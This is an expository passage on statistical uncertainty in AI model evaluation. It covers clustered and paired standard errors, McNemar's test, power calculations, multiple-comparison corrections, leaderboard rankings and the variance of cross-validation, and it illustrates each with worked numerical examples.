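Suppose a test has ten passages with ten questions on each. A model gets 10, 10, 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5 and 4 questions right, so its score is 80%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 4.0 points. The passage scores differ from their mean of eight by 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −3 and −4. The squares of these differences add up to 40, so the clustered standard error is $\sqrt{40}/100$, or 6.3 points.

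The ratio of the clustered variance to the ordinary one is the design effect, which is 2.5 here. Dividing the 100 questions by it gives an effective sample size of 40, so the test is about as informative as 40 unrelated questions. Ten passages are also very few for estimating the variance between passages. Anglin allows for this by reducing the effective sample size further, here to about 30, and then uses the Wilson formula. The resulting interval is 63% to 90%, whereas ignoring the passages would give 71% to 87%.

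For clusters of equal size $B$, the design effect is approximately

$$1+\rho(B-1)$$

where $\rho$, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. Even a small correlation does damage in large clusters. Anglin simulated a classifier with 90% accuracy on texts by 5 to 50 people, with about 30 texts from each person and a correlation of about 0.11. The design effect is then about 4.2, so the ordinary standard error is too small by a factor of two. An interval that ignored the authorship had a coverage of only about 65%.

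Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the questions give about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On the multilingual mathematics test MGSM it rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

When clusters are few, the clustered standard error is unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals based on it missed their target coverage on small tests. Only a Bayesian model with a separate accuracy for each cluster was reliable throughout, though the simulated data again came from that same model. Anglin's adjusted intervals do well without a prior, with 94.7% coverage for 20 people with 30 texts each. The bootstrap also has to account for clustering, by resampling whole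 clusters, such as people or passages.

How the test items were sampled matters more than whether some of them share an author. In Anglin's simulation, unadjusted intervals had the right coverage when texts were drawn individually at random from the whole population, even though many people contributed more than one text.

### Models that answer differently each time

Part of the variance in a language model's score comes from the choice of questions and part from the model's own randomness, and rerunning the model shrinks only the second part. If a tester asks each of $n$ questions $K$ times and averages all the results, and $q$ is again the model's probability of answering a given question correctly, the variance of the score is

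$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{K}\right)$$

Wang calls the first term data variance and the second prediction variance.

Miller works through a case in which $q$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes the first term 1/12 and the second 1/6. On a 30-question test, the standard error is then 9.1 points with one answer per question, 6.5 with four, 5.8 with ten and 5.4 with 64. With infinitely many answers it would still be 5.3. Treating the 64 answers to each of the 30 questions as 1,920 independent items would give a standard error of 1.1 points, about a fifth of the correct 5.4.

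Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster, so the design effect applies to them too. On the code benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, 59% to 95% of the variance was between questions. At those levels, ten answers to each of 100 questions give a score as precise as one answer to each of 105 to 158 questions.

Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls its randomness, doesn't solve the problem. In Miller's example, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer, so each $q$ becomes either 0 or 1. The second term disappears, but the first triples from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run is therefore as noisy as before, and repeating it no longer reduces the noise.

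These calculations matter in practice for small mathematics tests. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on two sets of competition problems, AIME'24 with 30 questions and AMC'23 with 40. One more right answer raises the score by 3.3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second. They ran each model 20 times with different random seeds, the numbers that set a program's random choices, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is probably a range between runs, because independent answers to 30 questions cannot have a true standard deviation above 9.1 points, and a later table in the paper shows none above 8.9 on AIME'24. Even a standard deviation of five points is larger than the change in score from one question on either test.

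They recommend averaging at least ten runs on such tests, which they call bootstrapping, although it involves no resampling of items. One of their models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, averaged 28.7% on AIME'24 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. By the binomial formula, a single run has a total standard error of 8.3 points. Subtracting the variance between runs leaves a standard error of 6.7 points from the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs reduces the total from 8.3 to about 6.9 points, and more runs cannot bring it below 6.7. On AIME'25, the next year's 30 questions, the same model averaged 22.3%. A gap of that size between two sets of 30 questions could easily arise by chance, although Hochlehnert and colleagues also consider the later set harder.

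Tests of AI agents can have more than two nested levels of random variation. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated tests of agents that operate software, with several scenarios, several configurations of each scenario, and repeated attempts at each configuration. A bootstrap that resampled only the attempts had 17% coverage. Resampling the configurations as well raised coverage to 56%, and resampling the scenarios too raised it to 95%.

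### No failures in *n* trials

A test sometimes turns up no failures at all, for example when a system processes 100 scans and misses no tumour. The normal interval for the failure rate is then 0% to 0%. A better answer comes from asking how high the failure rate $r$ could be before a clean record became implausible. The probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-r)^n$. Setting it to 5% gives

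$$(1-r)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 0 failures in 100 trials, the exact bound is 2.95% and the rule gives 3%. The system's true failure rate may well be much lower, but the test cannot show it. At a failure rate of 3%, the system would miss about 300 tumours in 10,000.

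This is a one-sided 95% bound, which puts the whole 5% risk of error on the high side. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% on that side, so its upper limit is higher, at 3.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials with no failures.

The trials must be independent here too. If the 100 scans came from 20 patients, and the system recognised either all of a patient's tumours or none, there would be only 20 independent trials and the bound would be 14%. Similarly, asking a language model ten harmful questions ten times each gives fewer independent trials than asking it a hundred different ones.

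### Whether benchmark items are a sample of anything

Every interval that accounts for uncertainty from the choice of test items assumes that the items were sampled at random, and few benchmarks meet that assumption. A committee wrote the AIME problems, for example, rather than drawing them at random from a larger pool. One can fairly object that a confidence interval then describes random sampling that never happened.

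One reply is to estimate accuracy only on the questions in the test, not on the wider population of questions. NIST calls this benchmark accuracy. The choice of questions then adds no uncertainty, leaving only the model's own randomness. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, the standard error of the ten-run average on AIME'24 falls from 6.9 points to 1.5. Its accuracy is 28.7%, plus or minus about three points, on those 30 problems, but the range for problems of that kind is about 15% to 42%. Both statements are correct, but people who cite a mathematics score nearly always mean something like the second.

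Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, make the choice explicit by using regression models that also estimate each item's difficulty. These models help to show where the variance comes from, but neither they nor the coverage simulations can show that the items represent a wider population. Even when Arawjo used real benchmark results, a computer drew the subsets at random, so the experiment confirmed the formulas under random sampling but did not test how the benchmarks' own items were chosen.

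For a hand-made test, the interval describes, at best approximately, the items that the same process would have produced. If a committee aims for the same mix of easy and hard problems every year, scores will vary less than the formula predicts. Scores on a benchmark built from a few sources will vary more, because its items are clustered in ways that nobody recorded. If the makers favoured unusually hard or tidy questions, the whole interval may be too high or too low for the cases that users care about.

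## Comparing models and choosing the size of a test set

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 82% on the same 500 items. Their standard errors are 1.8 and 1.7 points, so the 95% normal intervals run from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 78.6% to 85.4%. Each interval describes one model's accuracy rather than the gap between the two, so the overlap does not show that the models perform equally well, although readers often interpret it that way.

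These intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, which is 6.9 points. That is too strict, because it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low. If each model had its own 500 items, the two sampling errors would be independent and their variances would add up:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}=\sqrt{1.79^2+1.72^2}\approx 2.5 \text{ points}$$

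A gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if equally accurate models would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Here that takes 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points. Any gap between 4.9 and 6.9 points would therefore be significant even though the intervals overlap. (Intervals that don't overlap do imply a significant difference.)

Wang notes that one table in the technical report on Meta's Llama 3 models gives 95% intervals of around seven points either way. By the same arithmetic, two models must differ by $\sqrt{2}\times 7$, or about ten points, for the difference to be statistically significant, and many of the differences in the table are smaller.

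### Comparing item by item

Models A and B answered the same questions, so they shared much of their luck. If the 500 items happened to be easy, both scores went up and the gap hardly changed. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by looking at the difference on each item. Suppose the two models disagree on 10% of the items, as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 380 | 20 |
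| A wrong | 30 | 70 |

Let $a$ be the share of items that only A gets right and $b$ the share that only B gets right. On a random item, B's score minus A's is 1 with probability $b$, −1 with probability $a$, and otherwise 0. The average difference is $b-a$. The squared difference is 1 whenever the models disagree, so its average is $a+b$. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance for one item, and so

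$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{a+b-(b-a)^2}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.10-0.02^2}{500}}\approx 1.4 \text{ points}$$

The paired 95% interval for B's advantage is −0.8 to 4.8 points. The unpaired formula would give −2.9 to 6.9. Neither interval rules out that the models are equally good, but the paired one is 43% narrower and requires no extra test data.

How much pairing helps depends on how similar the models' mistakes are. Miller writes the paired standard error in terms of the correlation $r$ between the two models' item scores:

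$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.68. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, $r$ would be zero, the models would disagree on 31% of the items, and pairing would not make the comparison more precise. Readers cannot calculate $r$ from the two scores alone, so Miller asks developers to publish paired differences, their standard errors and the correlations.

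Miller illustrates the point with two invented models. "Galleon" leads by 2.5 points on the mathematics test MATH, while "Dreadnought" leads by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM. Dreadnought has won two tests out of three, and by larger margins. But the paired standard errors are 0.7, 2.1 and 1.7 points, so only Galleon's lead is significant. (The MGSM figure allows for clustering.)

Repeating a comparison on the same questions can make a gap look more certain than it is. Developers often plot two models' test accuracy during training, and one curve may stay above the other throughout. Wang considers a consistent lead necessary but not sufficient for concluding that one model is better, because every point on both curves is measured on the same questions.

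### McNemar's test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the items on which the models disagree. If the models are equally accurate, each disagreement is as likely to favour A as B. In the example, B won 30 of 50 disagreements. Fifty tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 20, in either direction, 20% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and 0.20 is far above the usual limit of 0.05. B would have needed to win at least 33 of the 50 disagreements for the p-value to fall below that limit.

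With many disagreements, there is a convenient approximation. If $n_A$ and $n_B$ count the items that only A and only B got right, then

$$\chi^2=\frac{(n_B-n_A)^2}{n_A+n_B}=\frac{(30-20)^2}{50}=2$$

The difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. The approximation gives a p-value of 0.16, which is somewhat too low. Subtracting 1 from the difference between the counts before squaring corrects for their being whole numbers and raises the p-value to 0.20. The *evalci* library uses the exact coin-flip calculation for fewer than 25 disagreements and the corrected approximation otherwise. For tests with partial credit, it offers a permutation test. This flips the sign of each item's difference at random, many times, and checks how often the average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

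The significance test uses only the 50 items on which the models disagree. The 450 on which they agree still affect the size of the gap, since 10 net wins are two percentage points on 500 items but only 0.2 points on 5,000.

McNemar's test compares two trained models. Showing that one training method is better than another also requires accounting for variation between training runs.

A p-value of 0.20 does not show that A and B are equally good either, because the paired interval still allows B to be almost five points better. To show that two models are practically equal, one has to choose a margin in advance and check that the interval lies inside it. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (Lin, 2026) did this for methods that pick which frames of a long video a model sees before answering a question. On 900 questions, Lin's own method beat evenly spaced frames by 1.2 points,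 with an interval from −1.7 to 4.1. This interval rules out a difference of five points in either direction, but not a gain of two or three.

### Power and the smallest detectable difference

The power of a comparison is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. If B's true advantage is two points, a comparison on 500 paired items has a power of only 29%. With separate test sets of 500 items each, the power would be 13%.

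Researchers usually aim for a power of at least 80%. For a significant result at the 5% level, the observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. Observed gaps scatter around the true gap $\delta$, and 80% of them will clear that bar if $\delta$ lies another 0.84 standard errors above it. So $\delta$ must be 2.80 standard errors. Putting in the paired standard error and solving for $n$ gives the number of items needed:

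$$n=\frac{2.80^2\left(a+b-\delta^2\right)}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times 0.0996}{0.0004}\approx 1{,}950$$

That is about four times as many items as in the example. The required number depends heavily on how often the models disagree:

| Share of items on which the models disagree | Standard error with 500 items | Items needed to detect a two-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 points | 970 |
| 10% | 1.4 points | 1,950 |
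| 20% | 2.0 points | 3,920 |
| 31% (unrelated mistakes) | 2.5 points | 6,040 |

The last row also applies to an unpaired comparison, where each model would need about 6,000 items of its own. Because $\delta$ is squared, detecting a one-point gap takes about four times as many items as detecting a two-point gap.

For an existing test set, the calculation can be reversed to find the smallest detectable difference. This is the true gap that would produce a significant result with 80% probability, and it equals 2.80 standard errors. With 500 items, it is about four points in the paired example and seven points unpaired. A developer who expects a two-point improvement can therefore calculate beforehand that the test will probably miss it.

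A significant result from such a test is also likely to exaggerate the true gap, as Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) warned in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. In the example, only observed gaps above 2.8 points are significant. If the true gap is two points, every significant result in B's favour overstates it, and the significant gaps average 3.7 points.

Miller's version of the formula also covers language models that answer differently each time. In one example, with 198 questions and one answer per question from each model, the smallest detectable difference is about 13 points. Collecting ten answers per question reduces it to 7.5 points. The reduction is this large because pairing has already removed part of the variation from the choice of questions, so the models' own randomness makes up more of what remains. Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference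 requires 969 questions under plausible assumptions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

In 2020, many popular tests were too small to reliably detect the improvements that researchers claimed on them. Card and colleagues studied GLUE, then a standard collection of language tasks. They estimated that the smallest detectable improvement over the best model of the time was 1.6 points on its paraphrase test MRPC, which has 1,725 items, but papers claiming a new record on MRPC had reported an average improvement of 0.6 points. Across the tasks, they estimated that only 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power. They had to predict how often the models agreed, because most of the papers did not report a significance test.

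Newer tasks have the same problem. According to Lin, papers on long-video question answering report gains of one to five points from a few hundred questions, but in Lin's experiments the smallest detectable difference with 200 questions was 8.3 to 10.4 points. Lin also drew 20,000 random subsets of 200 questions from the full set of 900. In 35.8% of these subsets, the method that scored lower on the full set scored higher.

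### Very small test subsets

Running a large benchmark is expensive, so some developers test on a small selection of its items, known as a micro-benchmark. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, asked how far apart two models' scores must be on the full benchmark for the micro-benchmark to rank them in the same order at least 80% of the time. They used existing results from 447 models on MMLU-Pro, a test of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. In each trial, they used some models' results to select the items and other models' results to test the selection.

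They compared random selection with several purpose-built methods. Anchor Points groups items on which models behave alike and picks one from the centre of each group. tinyBenchmarks does something similar after estimating the items' characteristics with a statistical model. After 100 trials, the smallest gaps that each method ranked reliably were as follows, in percentage points:

| Items | Random selection | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks |
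|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The figures for random selection are about what the paired formula predicts for models that disagree on roughly 30% of items. Careful selection helped with 50 items, but much less with 100. At that size, the uncertainty in these estimates (0.6 to 0.9 points) is about as large as the differences between methods. From around 250 items, random selection was competitive. Anchor Points did worst of all with 1,000 items. Nearly half of its groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark, so a few selected items represented many others.

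Putting two models in the right order 80% of the time requires a gap of only 0.84 standard errors, while detecting a significant difference with 80% power requires 2.80. With 50 randomly selected items, 2.80 standard errors would be roughly 21 points, and with 100 it would be roughly 14.

A micro-benchmark can still separate a weak model from a strong one, but it is much less useful for choosing between similar models, which is a common reason for running a test. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 models with eight billion parameters each. In 51% of the possible pairs, the two models scored within five points of each other on the full benchmark, which was too close for any of the methods to rank them reliably with 25 items.

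### When there are many comparisons

At a 5% significance level, an average of one in 20 comparisons between equally good models produces a false finding. Ten independent comparisons of this kind have about a 40% chance of producing at least one, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. Ranking nine models involves comparing 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, an average of 1.8 pairs would still show a significant difference.

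The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, $m$. At a level of 0.05, each comparison then has at most a $0.05/m$ chance of a false finding, so the chance of any false finding is at most 5%, whether or not the comparisons are independent. The correction also reduces power. Suppose models A and B had been tested on 2,000 items with the same pattern of answers, so that B won 120 disagreements and A won 80. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.006, which is convincing for a single comparison, but if the comparison were one of 36, the p-value would have to be below 0.0014. Detecting the two-point gap with 80% power takes about 4,100 items at that level, compared with about 1,950 at the 0.05 level.

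Holm's method, from 1979, recovers some of the lost power. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its limit. The looser limits are safe because the correction only has to cover comparisons with no real difference. Suppose there are $k$ of these. When the method reaches the first of them, at least $k$ comparisons remain, including that one, so the limit is no higher than $0.05/k$. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer differences, so the main reason to prefer Bonferroni's is simplicity.

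The Benjamini–Hochberg method, from 1995, instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. It compares the $i$-th smallest of the $m$ p-values with $0.05\,i/m$, finds the largest p-value that doesn't exceed its threshold, and counts that one and all smaller ones as findings. The standard guarantee requires the comparisons to be independent or positively related in a certain way.

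Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one on five tasks and gets the p-values in the first column:

| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 0.035 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Four tasks are significant without correction, one with Bonferroni's method, two with Holm's and all four with Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening, where a few false leads do little harm. A public claim that a model is better on a particular task calls for Holm's method. In either case, $m$ has to include every comparison the developer made, not just those in the final report.

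### Neighbouring ranks on leaderboards

As a demonstration of the library, *evalci* reanalyses a published ranking of nine language models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. It compares all 36 pairs and applies Holm's correction. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three were not significant:

| Higher-ranked model | Next model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 0.8 |
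| Llama 3 70B | Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3 8B | 1.3 |

All three gaps had an adjusted p-value of 0.065, just above the 0.05 threshold. Without the correction, each would have been significant at the 5% level. The comparison was also unpaired, because only the models' total scores were public. If the models' item scores had a correlation of 0.5, pairing would reduce the standard errors by about 29%, and all three gaps would be significant even after the correction. The published scores alone therefore could not establish the order of these models, even with 14,000 questions, but the reanalysis does not show that the models were equally good.

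*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applies paired tests to two other rankings to check whether the benchmarks have enough items to detect the displayed gaps with 80% power. For the ten best models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours did not meet this standard. On an older leaderboard with four tasks, 11 of 40 displayed rankings did not meet it. The standard requires a gap of about 2.80 standard errors, so some of the gaps that fell short may still have been statistically significant.

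### Claims of superiority without statistical support

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image analysis. The papers dealt with classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows disease, or segmentation, outlining a structure such as a tumour. More than 80% claimed their new method outperformed earlier ones. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether the difference was statistically significant.

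The claims were typically based on small differences and small test sets. The median difference between the two best methods was 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy for classification. The median test set had 500 images for classification and 62 for segmentation.

For the 174 papers that gave enough detail, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was in fact at least as good as the first. They used a Bayesian calculation with a prior that favours neither method. For models A and B, with their 30 wins and 20 losses, this calculation gives about 8%. The probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers. The share was lower for segmentation, despite its smaller test sets, because each image yields a detailed score instead of a single right or wrong answer.

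A claim with an 8% probability of being false is still very likely to be true, so this result does not mean that 86% of the claims were false. More worryingly, the probability exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers, where the evidence for the claimed winner was weak. These estimates depend on how often the two methods were right on the same images. The papers did not report this, so Christodoulou and colleagues used a typical value from tests of five kinds of neural network on 12 other imaging tasks. The conclusions held when they repeated the analysis with higher and lower values.

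They also estimated that a test set needs at least 4,000 images, eight times the median, to keep the probability of a false claim below 5% when the observed gain in accuracy is one point. Detecting a true one-point gap with 80% power requires more, about 7,800 images if the two models disagree on 10% of them.

Many widely used datasets are much smaller than that. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, looked at the most used fifth of the datasets on OpenML, a public repository, and found that more than half have fewer than 1,000 samples. Even if researchers used 1,000 samples for testing, the smallest detectable difference between two models that disagree on 10% of the items would be 2.8 points. TruthfulQA, a popular test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, has 817 questions, so at the same rate of disagreement the smallest detectable difference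 would be 3.1 points. Eve and colleagues do not count how many published claims fail for this reason, but they give the example of a public competition to detect cancer in images of lymph node tissue, where the differences between the top entries were not statistically significant.

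## Cross-validation and repeated training

Many researchers cannot get a test set of 1,000 items, let alone 4,000. If a study has 200 patients, holding back 40 for testing leaves only 160 for training, and the score of a model with 80% accuracy would still have a standard error of 6.3 percentage points. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off by testing on every patient, each time with a model that has not seen that patient. But the resulting score comes from several models, so it is less clear what the score estimates and how uncertain it is.

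### One trained model or a training procedure

A training procedure $\mathcal{A}$ turns a training set $D$ into a model $\mathcal{A}(D)$, whose true performance is $R(\mathcal{A}(D))$. A different training set of the same size would have produced a different model. Averaging over all such training sets gives the performance of the procedure:

$$\bar{R}=\mathbb{E}_D\left[R(\mathcal{A}(D))\right]$$

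A hospital installing a classifier needs to know how well that particular classifier performs, while a researcher comparing algorithms needs to know how well each performs on average across training sets. The two can differ greatly when there is little training data, as they did for the classifiers that Flint and colleagues trained on samples of 20 people.

A separate test set is used to estimate the performance of one trained model, so the intervals and paired tests for fixed models apply. Cross-validation mostly estimates the performance of the training procedure.

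### How K-fold cross-validation works

With 100 items and ten folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the items at random into ten groups of ten, called folds.
2. Set the first fold aside, train a model on the other 90 items, and score it on the ten it has not seen.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, training a new model from scratch every time.
4. Average the 100 item scores.

Researchers usually then train a final model on all 100 items and use that one. They don't test it on any of the ten folds. The average score comes from the ten earlier models, which were trained on only 90 items each, so it tends to be slightly too low for a procedure that trains on all 100.

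The cross-validation score does not necessarily describe the final model, even though both come from the same data. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) proves this for linear regression fitted by ordinary least squares, with normally distributed noise of constant variance. The fitted model's true error depends only on its coefficients, while the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the data and the fitted values. Once the inputs are fixed, the residuals are statistically independent of the coefficients, so the estimate contains no information about whether this particular model turned out better or worse than usual.

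Cross-validation estimates the average error of the models that a procedure would produce from samples of a given size. If two laboratories measured outcomes for the same inputs with independent noise, the first laboratory's cross-validation score would estimate the error of its own model no better than the second laboratory's score would.

The proof covers only this kind of regression. In simulations with logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the model's own error. They also found that the estimate tracked this error weakly when the fitting procedure penalised large coefficients. The distinction between the two targets matters less as the sample grows if the number of features (the input variables) stays fixed. Models from different training sets then become nearly the same, and cross-validation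 estimates both targets about equally well.

### Why the usual standard error is too small

People commonly compute the standard error of a cross-validation score either by treating the $n$ item scores as independent or by dividing the standard deviation of the $K$ fold scores by $\sqrt{K}$. Both methods ignore the dependence between folds. With 100 items and ten folds, any two training sets share 80 of their 90 items, and every test item also belongs to the training sets for the other nine folds, so an unusual item that distorts one model will distort most of them.

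Let $m=n/K$ be the number of items in a fold. The variance of the cross-validation score is then

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sigma^2+(m-1)\,\omega+(n-m)\,\gamma\right]$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single item's score, $\omega$ is the covariance between the scores of two items in the same fold, which are scored by the same model, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between the scores of two items in different folds. The usual formula keeps only $\sigma^2$.

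Very small covariances can matter because there are so many pairs of items. For example, if a test has 100 items, accuracy is 80% and the correlation between any two item scores is 0.01, treating all the items as one cluster gives a design effect of $1+0.01\times 99$, or about 2. This raises the standard error from 4.0 to 5.6 percentage points.

### The missing variance estimate

Estimating $\omega$ and $\gamma$ from the data and putting them into the formula cannot work in general. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, proved that no formula applied to the item scores from one run of K-fold cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of the variance for every distribution of the data.

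The proof first rules out formulas that use anything other than products of two item scores. There are three kinds of product: an item score times itself, times another score from the same fold, or times a score from a different fold. If $\mu$ is the expected score, these products average $\sigma^2+\mu^2$, $\omega+\mu^2$ and $\gamma+\mu^2$. To match the variance formula, their weights must be

$$a=\frac{1}{n},\qquad b=\frac{m-1}{n},\qquad c=\frac{n-m}{n}$$

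These weights add up to 1, so the result also contains an unwanted $\mu^2$. Removing it would require weights that add up to 0, which is a contradiction.

This problem does not arise when the items are independent, because the covariances are then zero and products of different items estimate $\mu^2$ alone, which we can subtract. In cross-validation we can estimate only the sum $\gamma+\mu^2$ and cannot tell how much of it is $\gamma$, because there are four unknowns and only three averages to find them from.

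Bengio and Grandvalet point out that repeating cross-validation with new random folds doesn't help, because the runs all use the same data and so are not independent. In their simulations of linear regression with 30 features, the neglected covariance between folds contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. When the data contained outliers, it mattered as much as $\sigma^2$ even with 20 observations per feature.

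The theorem does not rule out estimates with a small bias, or methods that train additional models.

### Measuring the error of cross-validation directly

Bates and colleagues simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features, only four of which carried any information, and computed the usual 90% intervals from cross-validation. The intervals missed the true error 31% of the time instead of the intended 10%. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve 90% coverage.

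Their remedy is to practise on the data at hand. If we hide one fold, we can run cross-validation on the rest and see how far its estimate falls from the score on the hidden fold. The procedure, which they call nested cross-validation, has these steps:

1. Divide the data into ten folds and set one aside.
2. Run ordinary cross-validation on the other nine, which gives an estimate $\hat{R}_{\text{CV}}$.
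3. Train one model on all nine folds and score it on the hidden fold, which gives $\hat{R}_{\text{out}}$.
4. Square the difference between the two scores.
5. Subtract the sampling variance of $\hat{R}_{\text{out}}$, which comes from the ordinary formula.
6. Repeat for every fold and for many random divisions of the data (they used 200), and average the results.

Step 5 is necessary because the hidden fold is small and its score is noisy too. If $R$ is the true performance of the model from step 3, the expected squared difference splits into two parts:

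$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R}_{\text{CV}}-\hat{R}_{\text{out}})^2\right]=\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R}_{\text{CV}}-R)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{R}_{\text{out}}-R)^2\right]$$

Subtracting the second part leaves an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation, and its square root replaces the standard error. The estimate avoids the theorem because it is unbiased for a nine-fold run on 90% of the data rather than for the full sample, and it therefore needs a small adjustment.

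The table gives the share of 90% intervals that missed the true error of the fitted model. The target is 10%.

| Data | Observations | Ordinary intervals | Nested intervals | Relative width of nested intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 20 features | 100 | 14% | 5% | 1.47 |
| Simulated, 1,000 features | 200 | 21% | 8% | 1.66 |
| Crops identified by radar | 50 | 14% | 8% | 1.21 |
| Crime rates of US communities | 50 | 24% | 14% | 2.82 |
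| Crime rates of US communities | 100 | 17% | 9% | 1.46 |

The nested intervals come much closer to the target, although 50 communities with 99 features each were too few even for them. They require about 1,000 times as many model fits, which took ten seconds on a personal computer for the 90-observation example but would be infeasible for a large neural network. Ordinary intervals do better when there are many observations per feature. For least-squares regression with 20 features, they became acceptable at about 400 observations. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* (Schulz-Kümpel, 2024) compares 13 interval methods on 19 tabular problems and recommends a subset.

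### Small brain-imaging studies, and what came after

In *Cross-validation failure* (2017), Varoquaux compared cross-validated accuracies in brain imaging with accuracies on large independent test sets. With about 100 samples, one estimate in 20 was at least ten percentage points too high, and another one in 20 was at least ten too low. Sampling error for a fixed classifier with 75% accuracy would account for seven points either way. Variation between training sets and correlations between brain scans add to that. The median sample size in the 642 studies Varoquaux collected was 89. Error bars based on the spread between folds were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been.

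Varoquaux also took recordings of a person looking at faces and places, and swapped the labels in every other session so that classifiers should do no better than chance. Nearly 50 standard combinations of classifier and data preparation scored between 44% and 52% with all 12 sessions. With only four sessions, one combination scored 71%.

Researchers still compute confidence intervals from the spread between folds. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) tested such intervals on 2,047 tabular datasets with a median of about 1,900 rows and found that nominal 95% intervals had only 55% coverage. Part of the shortfall arises because the intervals extend 1.96 standard errors either way, which is too few when the standard error is estimated from five fold scores. Even if the five folds were independent, coverage would be only 88%. Dependence between the folds probably explains much of the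 rest. Using the standard deviation of the fold scores without dividing it by $\sqrt{K}$ raised coverage to about 87%, but this is a rule of thumb with no theory behind it.

### Nested cross-validation for tuning

"Nested cross-validation" is also the name of an older and more common method with a different purpose. Most training procedures have hyperparameters, which are settings that the developer chooses, such as how strongly to penalise complicated models. If a developer tries 49 settings by cross-validation and reports the best score, the same items have served both to choose the setting and to evaluate it. (Tuning on the test set is the same mistake with a single split.)

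Nested cross-validation separates tuning from performance estimation. An outer loop sets one fold aside, and an inner loop runs cross-validation on the remaining folds for every setting and picks the best. The developer then trains a model with that setting on all the remaining folds and scores it on the outer fold, which was not used to choose the setting. The developer repeats the whole search for each outer fold and may get a different setting each time, so the average score describes the procedure including its tuning. With ten outer folds, ten inner folds and 49 settings, this takes 4,910 model fits.

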